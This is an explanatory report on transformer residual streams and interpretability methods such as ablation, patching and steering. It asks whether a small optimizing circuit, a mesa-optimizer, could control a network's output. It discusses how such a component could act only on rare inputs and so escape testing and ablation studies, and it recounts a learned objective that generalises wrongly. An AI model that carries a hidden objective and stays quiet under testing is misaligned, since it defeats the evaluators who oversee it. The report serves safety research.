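# Whether a small circuit can control a residual network whose output is a sum of many contributions

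## How a transformer adds up its components and reads out a choice

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, computes each output from a running sum of vectors added by thousands of small parts of the network. Suppose such a network consists mostly of heuristics, rules of thumb that map familiar inputs to suitable outputs, but also contains one small component that compares options against an objective and picks the best. Could that component determine the network's output, or would the other contributions to the sum outweigh it?

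The question comes from AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. Training is an optimizer because it searches over a network's parameters. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that runs its own search. No programmer writes down its objective; training only favours objectives that happened to produce good scores. In one of the paper's examples, training rewards an agent for reaching doors, and every door in the training mazes is red. The agent may learn to seek red things, and in a maze with blue doors it will then navigate skilfully to the wrong place.

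Hubinger and colleagues apply the word to a whole network and warn against reading it as a subsystem. This report uses "optimizing component" more narrowly, for one part of a network that runs such a search while the rest does not. If such a part could barely change the output, its objective would hardly matter, and one could judge the network by its heuristics. But if it could control the output in a few situations, ordinary testing might miss it, because the heuristics would produce nearly all the behaviour that testers see. To steer behaviour over time, the part would need to be able to change a single output, though that alone would not be enough.

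### The residual stream

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. This vector has a few hundred coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The stream only accumulates what the layers add, so each addition stays there unless a later layer adds its negative.

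A component is anything that adds a vector to the stream, whether an attention head, a neuron or a whole layer. In the field's shorthand, a component "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector, which is called its write. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers who name a circuit usually don't claim to have found the smallest such set.

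Even modest models have many components. Qwen3-4B-Base, one of the models that *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) analyzes, has 1,152 attention heads (32 in each of 36 layers) and far more neurons.

### Heads, neurons and normalisation

Attention heads move information between token positions. At the current position a head multiplies the stream by a learned matrix to get a query. At the current position and each earlier one it uses two more matrices to get a key and a value. The score of position j is the dot product of the query with that position's key, divided by the square root of the vectors' length d, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

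score_j = (q · k_j) / √d

weight_j = exp(score_j) / (sum of exp(score) over all available positions)

The attention weights are positive and sum to one. The head uses them to average the value vectors, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. The queries and keys determine where the head takes information from, and the values and output matrix determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues show that running each head separately and adding the results is algebraically the same as the usual textbook description, in which the network concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies them by a single output matrix. Each head can therefore count as its own term in the sum.

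Because the weights must total one, a head with nothing relevant to read still has to put its weight somewhere. In most trained models it goes to the first token, and researchers call such a position an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model, in which the first token received 46.7 percent of all attention on average and 83 percent in one layer. Induction heads, for example, look for an earlier copy of the current token and copy whatever came after it. When there is no earlier copy, they attend to the first token, where the value vector tends to be small, so the head writes little. The literature review in *BOS Summary* (2026) cites the view that the sink is an implicit no-op, but also newer work that finds information in it which affects the output.

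After the heads, each layer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), made up of neurons, which works on each position separately. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream using a nonlinear function, then adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the stream. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats single neurons as units, as it does heads. Training fixes each neuron's vector, so the input changes only the size and sign of what the neuron adds.

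Heads and neurons do not read the stream in its raw form. The network first divides it by a measure of its size, so that components get inputs of a steady scale. Many recent models use the root-mean-square size:

ρ = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²) / d)

d is the number of coordinates in the stream. After the division, the network multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and adds a learned constant. In both cases, the network normalises only the copy that a component reads, and the stream keeps accumulating component outputs.

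### From the sum to a choice

After the last layer, the network normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Often only two candidates matter. The margin is the logit of one minus the logit of the other, and it equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so its unit is the nat. A margin of 2 nats means that the model gives the favoured token about seven times the probability of its rival. Write e for the embedding, v_i for the write of component i, and x for the final state at the position where the model answers. Take the unembedding rows of the two tokens, subtract one from the other, multiply each coordinate by the final gain, and call the result w. Then:

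x = e + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_n

margin = (w · x) / ρ = (w · e + w · v₁ + w · v₂ + … + w · v_n) / ρ

The term (w · v_i)/ρ is the direct contribution of component i, the part of the margin that comes from its own write without passing through later components. These equations are exact. When Gao and Gao added up the contributions of all heads and MLPs on each prompt, the total matched the model's margin with a mean error of 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B. The gap is probably due to rounding, since they ran the models in a 16-bit format.

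Some recent models no longer give every output a weight of one. In *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each layer takes a weighted combination of earlier outputs, with weights that depend on the input. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses a version of this. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of open models, with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, that have several parallel streams and mix them between layers. The mixing matrix has no negative entries, and its rows and columns each sum to one, so mixing cannot amplify the streams. In both designs a layer still reads a sum of earlier outputs, but the coefficients vary with the input and would have to be added to the equations above as extra factors. GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen3 use the plain sum.

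### An example in two dimensions

In a simple example, the stream has two coordinates and the model must answer "yes" or "no". The unembedding row for "yes" is (5, 1) and the row for "no" is (−5, 1). With all gains equal to one, w is (10, 0). Two heads in one layer write to the stream, and then a neuron writes to it.

| Contributor | Vector added | w · v | Direct contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
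| Embedding | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Head 1 | (−1, 5) | −10 | −2 |
| Head 2 | (−0.5, 1) | −5 | −1 |
| Neuron | (2.5, 0) | +25 | +5 |
| Total | (1, 7) | +10 | +2 |

The final state is (1, 7). Its root-mean-square size is √((1 + 49)/2) = 5, and dividing the third column by 5 gives the fourth. The margin is 2 nats in favour of "yes". Head 1 writes a vector twice as long as the neuron's, but most of it lies along the second coordinate, which raises both logits equally and so cancels in the margin.

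Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a real model almost as small as this. It has one layer, two heads, eight coordinates, no MLP and no normalisation, so its logits are a plain sum. Each input names two people and then repeats one of them, and the model has to output the other name. It makes no errors. One head writes mostly along the sum of the two names' vectors, which raises the logits of both names above the rest of the vocabulary. The other writes mostly along their difference, which determines which name the model outputs, though it also writes to some extent along the sum. A version with only one head gives each of the two names a probability of about one half.

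### Removing, moving and adding vectors

A component's direct contribution measures what it added to the output in one run of the model. It does not measure what would change if the component were missing, because each write depends nonlinearly on the writes before it. Attention heads compute queries and keys from the stream and turn them into attention weights with a softmax. Neurons apply a nonlinear function to their input, and normalisation divides everything by a number to which every component contributes. Elhage and colleagues point out that in a model with only attention, ignoring normalisation, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens if one records the attention weights from one run and holds them fixed in a second.

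Researchers therefore intervene, for example by ablating a component, which removes its write and lets the rest of the network run without it. Zero ablation replaces the write with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average write over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network.

Ablating head 1 in the example can change the margin by an amount very different from the head's direct contribution. That contribution is −2 nats, so removing it from the sum gives a margin of 4. Subtracting only the head's write from the final state gives a margin of 10, because the state becomes (2, 2), whose size is 2 instead of 5, and every other contribution grows by a factor of 2.5. The result changes again if the neuron reads the second coordinate (ignoring normalisation at its input) and writes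 only the amount by which that coordinate exceeds 4.5. In the full run it reads 7 and writes 2.5. Without head 1 it reads 2 and writes nothing, the final state is (−0.5, 2), and the margin is about −3.4. Head 1 is then the reason the model answers "yes", even though its direct contribution favours "no".

The normalisation effect alone is large in real models. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured two quantities for each attention head in GPT-2 Small. The first was the head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit. The second was the change in that logit when they subtracted the head's write from the final state and normalised again. Over 1,000 stretches of text, the two differed on average by 49 percent of the typical size of the change. In a copy of the model they had retrained to work without normalisation, the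 difference was zero. This comparison leaves out the reactions of later components, which a full ablation would include.

Patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, saves an internal vector, and substitutes it for the corresponding vector while the model runs on a different prompt. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool that lets non-experts do this, gives a simple example. The model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". Replacing one layer-20 vector with the vector at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer to "Paris". Whatever the two prompts have in common stays the same, so the change isolates what differs between them.

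Copying a vector from a run that lacks a behaviour into one that has it tests whether the vector is necessary, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an output that needs two components. Breaking either one breaks the output, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one brings the output back, and breaking one has no visible effect. A refinement called path patching lets the changed vector reach only one chosen later component, which helps separate a component's direct effects from its effects through other components.

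The last method, steering, adds a vector to the stream and leaves the existing writes in place. The vector usually comes from a comparison. Sun and colleagues, for instance, average the difference in the stream between prompts with an instruction and the same prompts without it. A large enough vector in almost any direction will disturb a model's output, so researchers need to justify the vector's size and run a control. Gao and Gao set the size to the difference measured in the model between two matched prompts, and repeat the test with a random vector of equal length.

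## The case that a single circuit is diluted

With thousands of terms in the sum, it is natural to think that no single one can matter much. Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs as follows:

1. A residual network's output is a sum over a huge number of paths from input to output.
2. The paths are largely independent of each other.
3. Removing one of them therefore changes the output very little.
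4. So no small circuit controls the output, and an optimizing component would be a small circuit.

No published work seems to make this whole inference. Researchers who study residual networks have supplied the premises, but they draw conclusions about how to train or shrink networks. People who write about AI risk have made related arguments. One informal suggestion is that a large, well-regularised network approximates a weighted mixture of very many small models, much like Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that averages over every computable hypothesis. Such a network would generalise well on familiar kinds of data, and an optimizer inside it would make no difference there. The suggestion does not cover unfamiliar data, which is where the agent that learned to seek red things went wrong. An unfinished online essay, *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, tries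 to show that deep learning lacks the properties that led natural selection to produce an inner optimizer. That would be a reason to think that no inner optimizer will form, whereas the dilution argument is that one could do little if it did form.

### Counting the paths

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) introduced the picture of many paths in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. They studied image classifiers made of modules that, like a transformer's layers, add their outputs to a running vector. Let y₀ be the input and f₁, f₂ and f₃ the functions that three modules compute. Then:

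y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀)

y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁) = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂) = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

The signal can either pass through each module's function or take the skip connection around it. A path is one set of these choices, so n modules give 2ⁿ paths. Three modules give eight paths, and 54 give about 18 quadrillion. A network without skip connections has only one path through its layers.

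Veit and colleagues then trained a 110-layer residual network with 54 modules on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and deleted or reordered its modules without retraining it. Deleting a single module had no noticeable effect unless it was one of the few that also shrink the image, and then the effect was modest. Deleting any layer of a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections, reduced its accuracy to chance. When they swapped random pairs of modules in the residual network, its error rose smoothly with the amount of disorder. They took this as a sign that the paths do not strongly depend on each other, though they conceded that residual networks are "not strict ensembles".

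Deleting ten modules leaves only one path in 1,024, yet the error rose to just 20 percent or so, from about 6 percent in the intact network. After twenty deletions performance dropped severely. Veit and colleagues explain this by the length of the paths. More than 95 percent of them go through between 19 and 35 modules. But almost all the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights during training, came from paths through 5 to 17 modules, which make up 0.45 percent of the total. Short paths are more likely to survive a deletion. If C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x modules out of n, the share of paths of length x that survives d deletions is

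C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

When ten of the 54 modules are deleted, about 34 percent of the five-module paths and about 10 percent of the ten-module paths survive. As a check, Veit and colleagues trained a network from scratch with only 23 randomly chosen modules active in each training step, which keeps the paths short. This network did as well as the full one, with an error of 5.96 percent compared with 6.10 percent.

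### Deleting layers from language models

Transformers are similarly robust. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeats the deletion test on a language model and finds that only the first layer is crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raises the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly it predicts text.

A year later, *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) reported a larger experiment on four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Lad and colleagues either deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy, except when the change involved the first layer, which did far more damage. In the middle of the network, swaps did less harm than deletions, and models with more layers were more robust. Lad and colleagues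 favour an explanation close to the dilution argument. They suspect that residual connections let training build an ensemble of fairly shallow subnetworks, and that many components in the second half of the model jointly determine the next token, so interfering with one is unlikely to be destructive.

These results seem to support dilution. A layer contains dozens of heads and thousands of neurons, so if a whole layer is dispensable, a circuit of three heads should be even more so. However, a loss of 5 to 28 percent of accuracy is small only on average. Many individual predictions did depend on the missing layer, which matters because the question about an optimizing component is whether it can determine particular choices.

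### Depth as averaging

More recent work gives the ensemble picture a mathematical form. In *On residual network depth* (2025), Dherin and Munn multiply the output of every module by a constant λ and expand the result in powers of λ. If z is the vector that enters the first of n modules, and F₁ to F_n are the functions they compute, the vector that leaves the last one is

z + λ · (sum of F_i(z) over all i) + λ² · (sum of F_j′(z) F_i(z) over all pairs i < j) + terms of order λ³

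The matrix F_j′(z) is the derivative of F_j at z. The first sum has n members, each using a single module, and the second has n(n − 1)/2, each combining two. Adding layers therefore adds members to the ensemble. If λ is 1/n, the first sum becomes an ordinary average, so the weight of any one module is diluted as the network gets deeper. Dherin and Munn tested the scaling on convolutional image networks and left transformers for later work.

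For language models, the main evidence is statistical. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compared three accounts of what layers do. Each layer might build a more abstract result from the one before, the layers might take small steps along a smooth curve, or each might make its own noisy attempt at much the same transformation, so that the errors partly cancel. In Pythia-410M, the middle layers all turned the residual stream by similarly small angles for 99.6 percent of tokens, which doesn't look like layers building increasingly abstract results. In deeper Pythia models the angles were smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Successive updates also had little correlation with each other, which counts against a smooth curve.

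Liu and colleagues then fitted a formula for a model's loss, its average prediction error:

loss = a / m^α + b / ℓ^β + c / D^γ + L₀

Here m is the width of the residual stream, ℓ the number of layers, D the amount of training data and L₀ the floor on the loss. They estimated the depth exponent β at 1.2 ± 0.3, using around 200 data points reconstructed from Chinchilla, a family of language models that DeepMind trained at many sizes. If the layers average out their errors, the exponent should be 1, because the mean of ℓ independent errors has a typical size proportional to 1/√ℓ, and near its minimum the loss grows with the square of the error. In small residual networks that Liu and colleagues trained to imitate deeper ones, the exponent was close to 1 when the deeper network's layers had unrelated weights. When those layers all had the same weights, which makes the curve smooth, the exponent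 approached 3 once training had converged.

A measured exponent of 1.2 is therefore evidence against smooth steps and is consistent with averaging, but Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out another mechanism with the same exponent. They also say they based the formula on earlier findings and did not derive it. The loss is also a mean over ordinary text, so a component that acts on one prompt in ten thousand would have no visible effect on it.

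Peng, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) trace the similarity between layers to the softmax in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention*. They trained small attention-only models to find the two context tokens most similar to a query and average their labels. With softmax attention, the loss above its floor fell in inverse proportion to depth for every data distribution they tried. With linear attention, which cannot focus on a few tokens and ignore the rest, the loss stopped falling after a layer or two. Softmax attention lets each layer look up the relevant tokens for itself, so the layers make separate attempts at the same task.

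For L layers, Peng and colleagues split the loss exactly:

loss = C + (A − C) / L

A is the average squared error of a single layer's prediction, and C is the average product of two different layers' errors, which measures the error they share. Adding layers reduces only the error they do not share. But Peng and colleagues built averaging into this model by multiplying each layer's output by 1/L and keeping the context fixed, so that no layer could build on another's result. They did find similar signs of inverse-depth scaling in versions closer to a standard transformer. They also raise the possibility that a few layers perform the essential computation while the others mostly average away leftover errors. Such a network could follow the same scaling law and still depend on those few layers.

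### The first and last layers

Averaging describes only the middle of the network. Liu and colleagues found that the first and last layers of the Pythia models rotate the residual stream by nearly 90 degrees, regardless of the model's depth. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, because the model's predictions become almost random without it. In the Pythia models, swapping the last two layers did about as much damage as removing the first.

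Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, replaced one layer's weights with another's for all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 Medium, and measured the change in the output distribution by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Nine of the ten most interchangeable pairs lay within layers 4 to 8 (counting from 0), with divergences of about 0.04 nats. Every pair that included the first or last layer gave more than 2 nats. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-8B, accuracy collapses when one skips or repeats a block of layers that straddles layer 6, while skipping layers after layer 25 is roughly neutral. So a circuit in the middle of a network may have many near-duplicates around it, but one at either end has few or none.

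### Paths are not separate voters

The premises have deeper problems than these exceptions. Expanding y₃ gave terms such as f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)). This can be split into f₂(y₀) + f₂(f₁(y₀)), with one term for each path, only if f₂ is linear.

Suppose that y₀ is 1, that f₁ returns its input unchanged, and that f₂ returns the amount by which its input exceeds 1.5, or zero if it doesn't. The first module brings the running total to 2, the second adds 0.5, and the output is 2.5. Taken separately, the path that skips both modules gives 1, f₁ alone gives 1, f₂ alone gives 0, and f₁ followed by f₂ gives 0, for a total of 2. No single path accounts for the missing 0.5, because it arises only when f₂ receives the sum of y₀ and the first module's output.

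Dherin and Munn avoid this mistake because the second-order terms in their formula apply the derivative of one module to the output of another rather than simply chaining the two. But the formula is an expansion for small λ, and λ is 1 in a standard transformer. In the example, f₂ and all its derivatives are zero at the starting point, so the formula also gives 2.

Path counting is exact for gradients. The derivative of the output with respect to the input is a product of factors, each the identity plus the derivative of one module, and *Transforming Rank* (2026) expands this product into one term per path. Veit and colleagues' finding about short paths therefore has a sound basis. But gradients describe how the output responds to tiny changes around one input, and a component that switches on and writes a large vector makes a large change.

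Even taken at face value, the number of paths doesn't favour dilution, because paths share modules. Dherin and Munn give this sharing as the reason why the comparison with an ensemble is inexact. Each module lies on half of all paths, so only one path in 1,024 avoids every module in a circuit of ten. If all paths contributed equally to the output, deleting ten of the 54 modules would have affected nearly all the contributions and should have ruined the network. The network still classified about 80 percent of the images correctly, so the paths must contribute unequally.

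*Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) offers another explanation of the lesion results. It proposes that successive layers refine an estimate of the same features, so later layers can still work when one is removed because the estimate they receive is only a little rougher. Greff and colleagues checked this on 5,000 images in a 50-layer network with four stages. In the first three stages, the average difference between each layer's estimate and the stage's final value was close to zero, and the spread of these differences narrowed from layer to layer. They also note that the shuffling experiment moved modules only within a stage, where they would expect the features to be alike. If they are right, the layers depend on each other a good deal. Most of the corrections are small, but the lesion results don't rule out a large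 one on an unusual input.

### A sum is not a mean

In an average of n votes, each vote has a weight of 1/n, so each added vote reduces the weight of the others. The equations in *Depth Memory* (2026) show that the residual stream has no such factor, so adding a thousand components doesn't change the length of any given write. Dherin and Munn get an average only by adding the factor 1/n themselves. In their 1,000-layer networks, this gave an accuracy of 81.5 percent, compared with 86.8 percent for 1/√n and 88.3 percent for the ordinary sum with normalisation.

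The network divides the stream by its size before reading the output, which can shrink a write's effect. Engineers call this "dilution". *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* explains that all layer outputs have the same weight, so each layer's share shrinks as the stream grows with depth. The stream grows faster the more the writes agree in direction. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that it tends to grow unless new writes systematically oppose what is already there.

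Yet the same paper points out that a layer can learn to write larger vectors to keep up with the growing stream. *SiameseNorm* (2026) reports nearly exponential growth of the stream and argues that later layers are under pressure to do this, although such large outputs are hard to learn. Later layers do compensate to some extent. Lad and colleagues measured the MLP outputs of 11 models and found that their size grows with depth and peaks in the final layers. This compensation is limited because a layer reads a normalised copy of the stream, so it cannot adjust to the stream's actual size at a particular token.

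Dilution is a real engineering problem. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 400 million parameters in different shapes. In the standard design, going from 16 layers to 32 narrower ones raised the loss from 2.759 to 2.782. With Attention Residuals in place of the plain sum, the same change lowered the loss from 2.751 to 2.718. Chen and colleagues, who designed Attention Residuals, report that the scheme also made the size of layer outputs more uniform across depth in a 48-billion-parameter model. These results concern how useful an extra layer is on average and how hard it is to train, and they set no upper limit on how much one component can add to the sum on a given input.

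### Unnecessary but sufficient

Deleting a component shows whether the output depends on what the component normally writes. We also need to know how the output changes when the component writes something else to tell whether it could control the output.

Suppose 100 heuristics in a model each add 0.03 nats in favour of "yes", for a margin of 3 nats. Another component writes nothing on ordinary prompts, but on a rare kind of prompt it adds 8 nats in favour of "no". If we ignore normalisation and the reactions of later components, this component changes the margin on those rare prompts from +3 to −5, and the model answers "no". If one prompt in 10,000 is of that kind, deleting the component changes the margin by an average of only 0.0008 nats over a large test set, so researchers would probably call it redundant.

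Suppose the model contains two such components. On the rare prompts the margin is now −13, and deleting either one leaves it at −5. Either one alone is enough to reverse the answer, so neither is necessary, even on the prompts where they act. Deleting both would reveal their effect, but a researcher would have to know which two to delete. Real networks also have less exact forms of backup, in which later components make up for a missing write.

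Measurements on real models support the same conclusion, though less clearly. When Garcia deleted one layer from Qwen3-8B, perplexity rose by 2.5 percent or 9.6 percent, depending on the method for choosing a dispensable layer. The smaller figure corresponds to about 0.025 nats of loss. A layer overwritten with its neighbour's weights still writes a vector, but the wrong one. Overwriting layers this way moved the output distribution by an average of 1.13 nats over 32 neighbouring pairs, counting the worse direction for each pair. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because divergence and loss are different quantities and Garcia picked the deleted layers for being dispensable. Still, it suggests that a layer can do far more damage by writing the wrong vector than by writing none.

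Liu and colleagues, who found evidence of averaging, also tested whether restoring a single vector could recover a model's answer. Pythia-12B completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They corrupted the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which made the model fail, and then restored the residual stream from the intact run at one position and layer. In some places this was enough to recover the answer. These places formed two groups, an earlier one that seems to retrieve facts about the Space Needle and a later one that extracts the city. Within each group the effect varied from layer to layer, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of redundancy, and they suggest that averaging happens inside such groups. The restored vector contained everything that earlier layers had written at that position, so the experiment doesn't show whether restoring a single head or neuron would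 be enough.

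## When one term decides a sum: size, direction and agreement

The dilution argument counts contributors. It does not ask in which direction they write or whether they agree, and both can matter more than their number. The argument that a small circuit can control a network's output starts from these two omissions. It needs five premises:

1. A given choice depends on the projection of the residual stream onto one direction, or a few.
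2. On some inputs, a small circuit supplies most of that projection, or acts as a gate on the components that supply it.
3. The rest of the network does not cancel the circuit's effect.
4. Training produces such a circuit, or at least does not remove it.
5. The circuit reaches its choice by searching over options and comparing them against an objective.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough for control. A crude switch that makes the model answer "no" whenever a certain word appears would satisfy them. Premise 4 adds that such circuits occur in networks that people train, and premise 5 adds that the circuit is an optimizing component. Someone who rejects premise 5 can still accept that small circuits sometimes control outputs.

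When only two tokens compete, premise 1 is true by construction. The margin is (w · x)/ρ, so its sign depends on the final state x only through the projection of x onto w. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) calls w the logit difference direction. A choice among k tokens depends on at most k − 1 such directions, so a choice among five answers depends on at most four directions out of thousands. Inside the network, we need experiments to find out whether a later component's behaviour depends on a single direction.

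### One direction can have many writers

Such experiments often succeed. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that in a range of models, a single direction captures most of the difference between positive and negative text. Removing it eliminated 76 percent of one model's above-chance accuracy on a standard sentiment test. The paper also traces the direction to a small subset of heads and neurons, which fits premise 2. The removal experiment does not show this by itself, because any number of components can write along the same direction, and removing the direction removes all their contributions at once.

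The difference shows up when language models write one wrong plus or minus sign in a long calculation but do the rest of the arithmetic correctly. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) gave determinants and integrals to five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, and identified a direction in the stream that favours one sign over the other. In Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting this direction reversed 13 of 14 integration errors in which the model had written a minus. Subtracting the same amount left all 72 correct plus signs intact, and random directions of matching size had no effect.

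In Phi-4 the same procedure reversed almost nothing, although the sign emerges just as late in the network. About 15 of Phi-4's layers write the sign redundantly, and its logit exceeds the alternative's by a median of 17.8. Even in the models that responded, no single attention head accounted for the push. So the sign experiments support premise 1 much better than premise 2.

A component can also write strongly along a decision direction without making the decision. When Llama is writing a plus, the MLP in layer 79 adds an average of 3 to 9 logits in favour of the plus, depending on the task and on whether the plus is correct. When Llama is writing a minus, the same MLP supports the minus. Agarwal and colleagues call such a layer an amplifier. Its direct contribution is large, but its direction depends on the layer's input. In Qwen-2.5-72B, two layers instead push towards minus whatever the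 right answer is. The model still writes correct plus signs because a layer between those two pushes hardest towards plus.

To support premise 2, an experimenter therefore has to change what the circuit itself writes and show that the choice changes with it. A large direct contribution is weaker evidence, though it shows that contributions can be very unequal. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examines 50 small models that distinguish two classes of elliptic curves. The MLP in one layer contributes on average 3.2 times as much to the margin as the other MLP and 7.5 times as much as an individual head. In a language model, Gao and Gao found that 14 of Qwen3-4B's 1,152 heads carry half of the heads' direct effect on one kind of answer.

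### One write against a thousand random ones

To work out how strongly a single component would have to write to outweigh all the others, suppose it writes a vector of length b. Let c be the cosine of the angle between this vector and w (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular). The projection of the vector onto w is then bc.

Against it stand N other writes, each of length s, in independent random directions of a stream with d coordinates. The squared cosines between a vector and d perpendicular axes add up to 1. A random vector favours none of the axes, so its squared cosine with any given direction averages 1/d, and its typical cosine is 1/√d. One random write therefore has a typical projection of s/√d onto w. Some of these projections are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel. For independent terms with mean zero the squares add, which gives

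typical total of the others = s · √(N/d)

ratio of the single write to that total = (bc/s) · √(d/N)

If a stream has 4,096 coordinates and 1,024 competing writes, a single write of the same length as each of the others that points exactly along w contributes √(4,096/1,024) = 2 times their typical total in that direction. It outweighs them because nearly all the length of each competing write lies in directions that do not affect this choice. Their total is close to normally distributed, so it would exceed the single write in the opposite direction only about 2 percent of the time.

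The dilution argument gives a different answer because it implicitly treats the circuit as one more random write. The circuit's cosine would then be about 1/√d, or 1/64, and with equal lengths the ratio would fall to 1/√N, or 1/32. That is correct for a component with no particular relation to the choice, but a circuit that training has shaped to affect this choice would have a much larger cosine.

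The ratio also depends on the model's shape. Doubling the number of components divides it by √2, and doubling the width of the stream multiplies it by √2. If both grow at the same rate, the strength of an aligned write relative to the noise stays the same.

### Agreement is harder to beat than noise

The other writes can outweigh the single write if they agree even slightly. If their cosines with the direction of the opposite answer average m instead of zero, their projections add up to about N · s · m. With 1,024 writes and an average cosine of 0.01, the total is 10.24 s, about ten times the single write.

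| Average cosine of the other 1,024 writes with the opposite answer | Size of their total on w | Single aligned write of equal length, as a multiple of that total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random directions) | typically 0.5 s | 2 |
| 0.001 | about 1 s, give or take 0.5 s | 1 |
| 0.01 | about 10 s, give or take 0.5 s | 0.1 |

An average cosine of 0.01 is smaller than the typical cosine of a random vector in this space, 0.016, so nobody could detect the agreement by inspecting one write. As the model gets bigger, the agreement's total effect grows in proportion to N, while noise grows with the square root of N. So a well-aligned write can overcome a thousand unrelated contributions, but not a thousand whose directions slightly agree.

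To overcome that agreement, a circuit would need ten aligned components, a write ten times as large as each of the others, or a way to stop the others from writing. Large writes are possible because a few coordinates of the residual stream can reach values, called massive activations, that are orders of magnitude above the rest.

Cosines of this size matter in real models. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) is about how a language model assembles a word from several tokens. Three attention heads in one layer write vectors whose cosine with the word's standard embedding averages 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Patching the outputs of all three heads at once closed 39 percent of the gap between a failed run and a successful one, even though the vectors they write are almost perpendicular to the embedding.

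Factual recall also relies on agreement. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" in Pythia-2.8B. Some heads attend to the subject and raise the logits of things connected with the Colosseum, such as Rome and Italy. Others attend to the relation and raise the logits of many countries, including Italy. The subject heads do this whatever the question is, so they raise the logit of "basketball" even when the prompt is about Michael Jordan's country. Most of the mechanisms could not do the task alone, but together they produce the right answer.

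The model that Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* has one layer and no normalisation, so each logit is a sum of three parts, which come from the current token, the attention heads and the MLP. The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", although the current token's part scores " Mrs" highest, the attention part "ely" and the MLP part "ATION". "E" has the highest total because all three parts score it fairly high. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is larger than the one from "IN" to "E", but the other parts reliably outweigh it.

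Turner and colleagues' measurements also bear on premise 4. For a sample of the model's connections, they measured how much each one changes the output and whether removing it raises or lowers the training loss. The connections with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful, and the strongest helpful ones had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Strong connections that make predictions worse are evidently rare after training. A strong circuit could still exist if it improves predictions during training or hardly ever acts on training data.

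### Real writes are not random

The square-root rule for noise depends on the terms being independent. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) discuss the same issue in elections, where they study how likely a single vote is to be decisive. If people vote at random, the standard deviation of the average of n votes falls as 1/√n, but more general models of voting give other rates.

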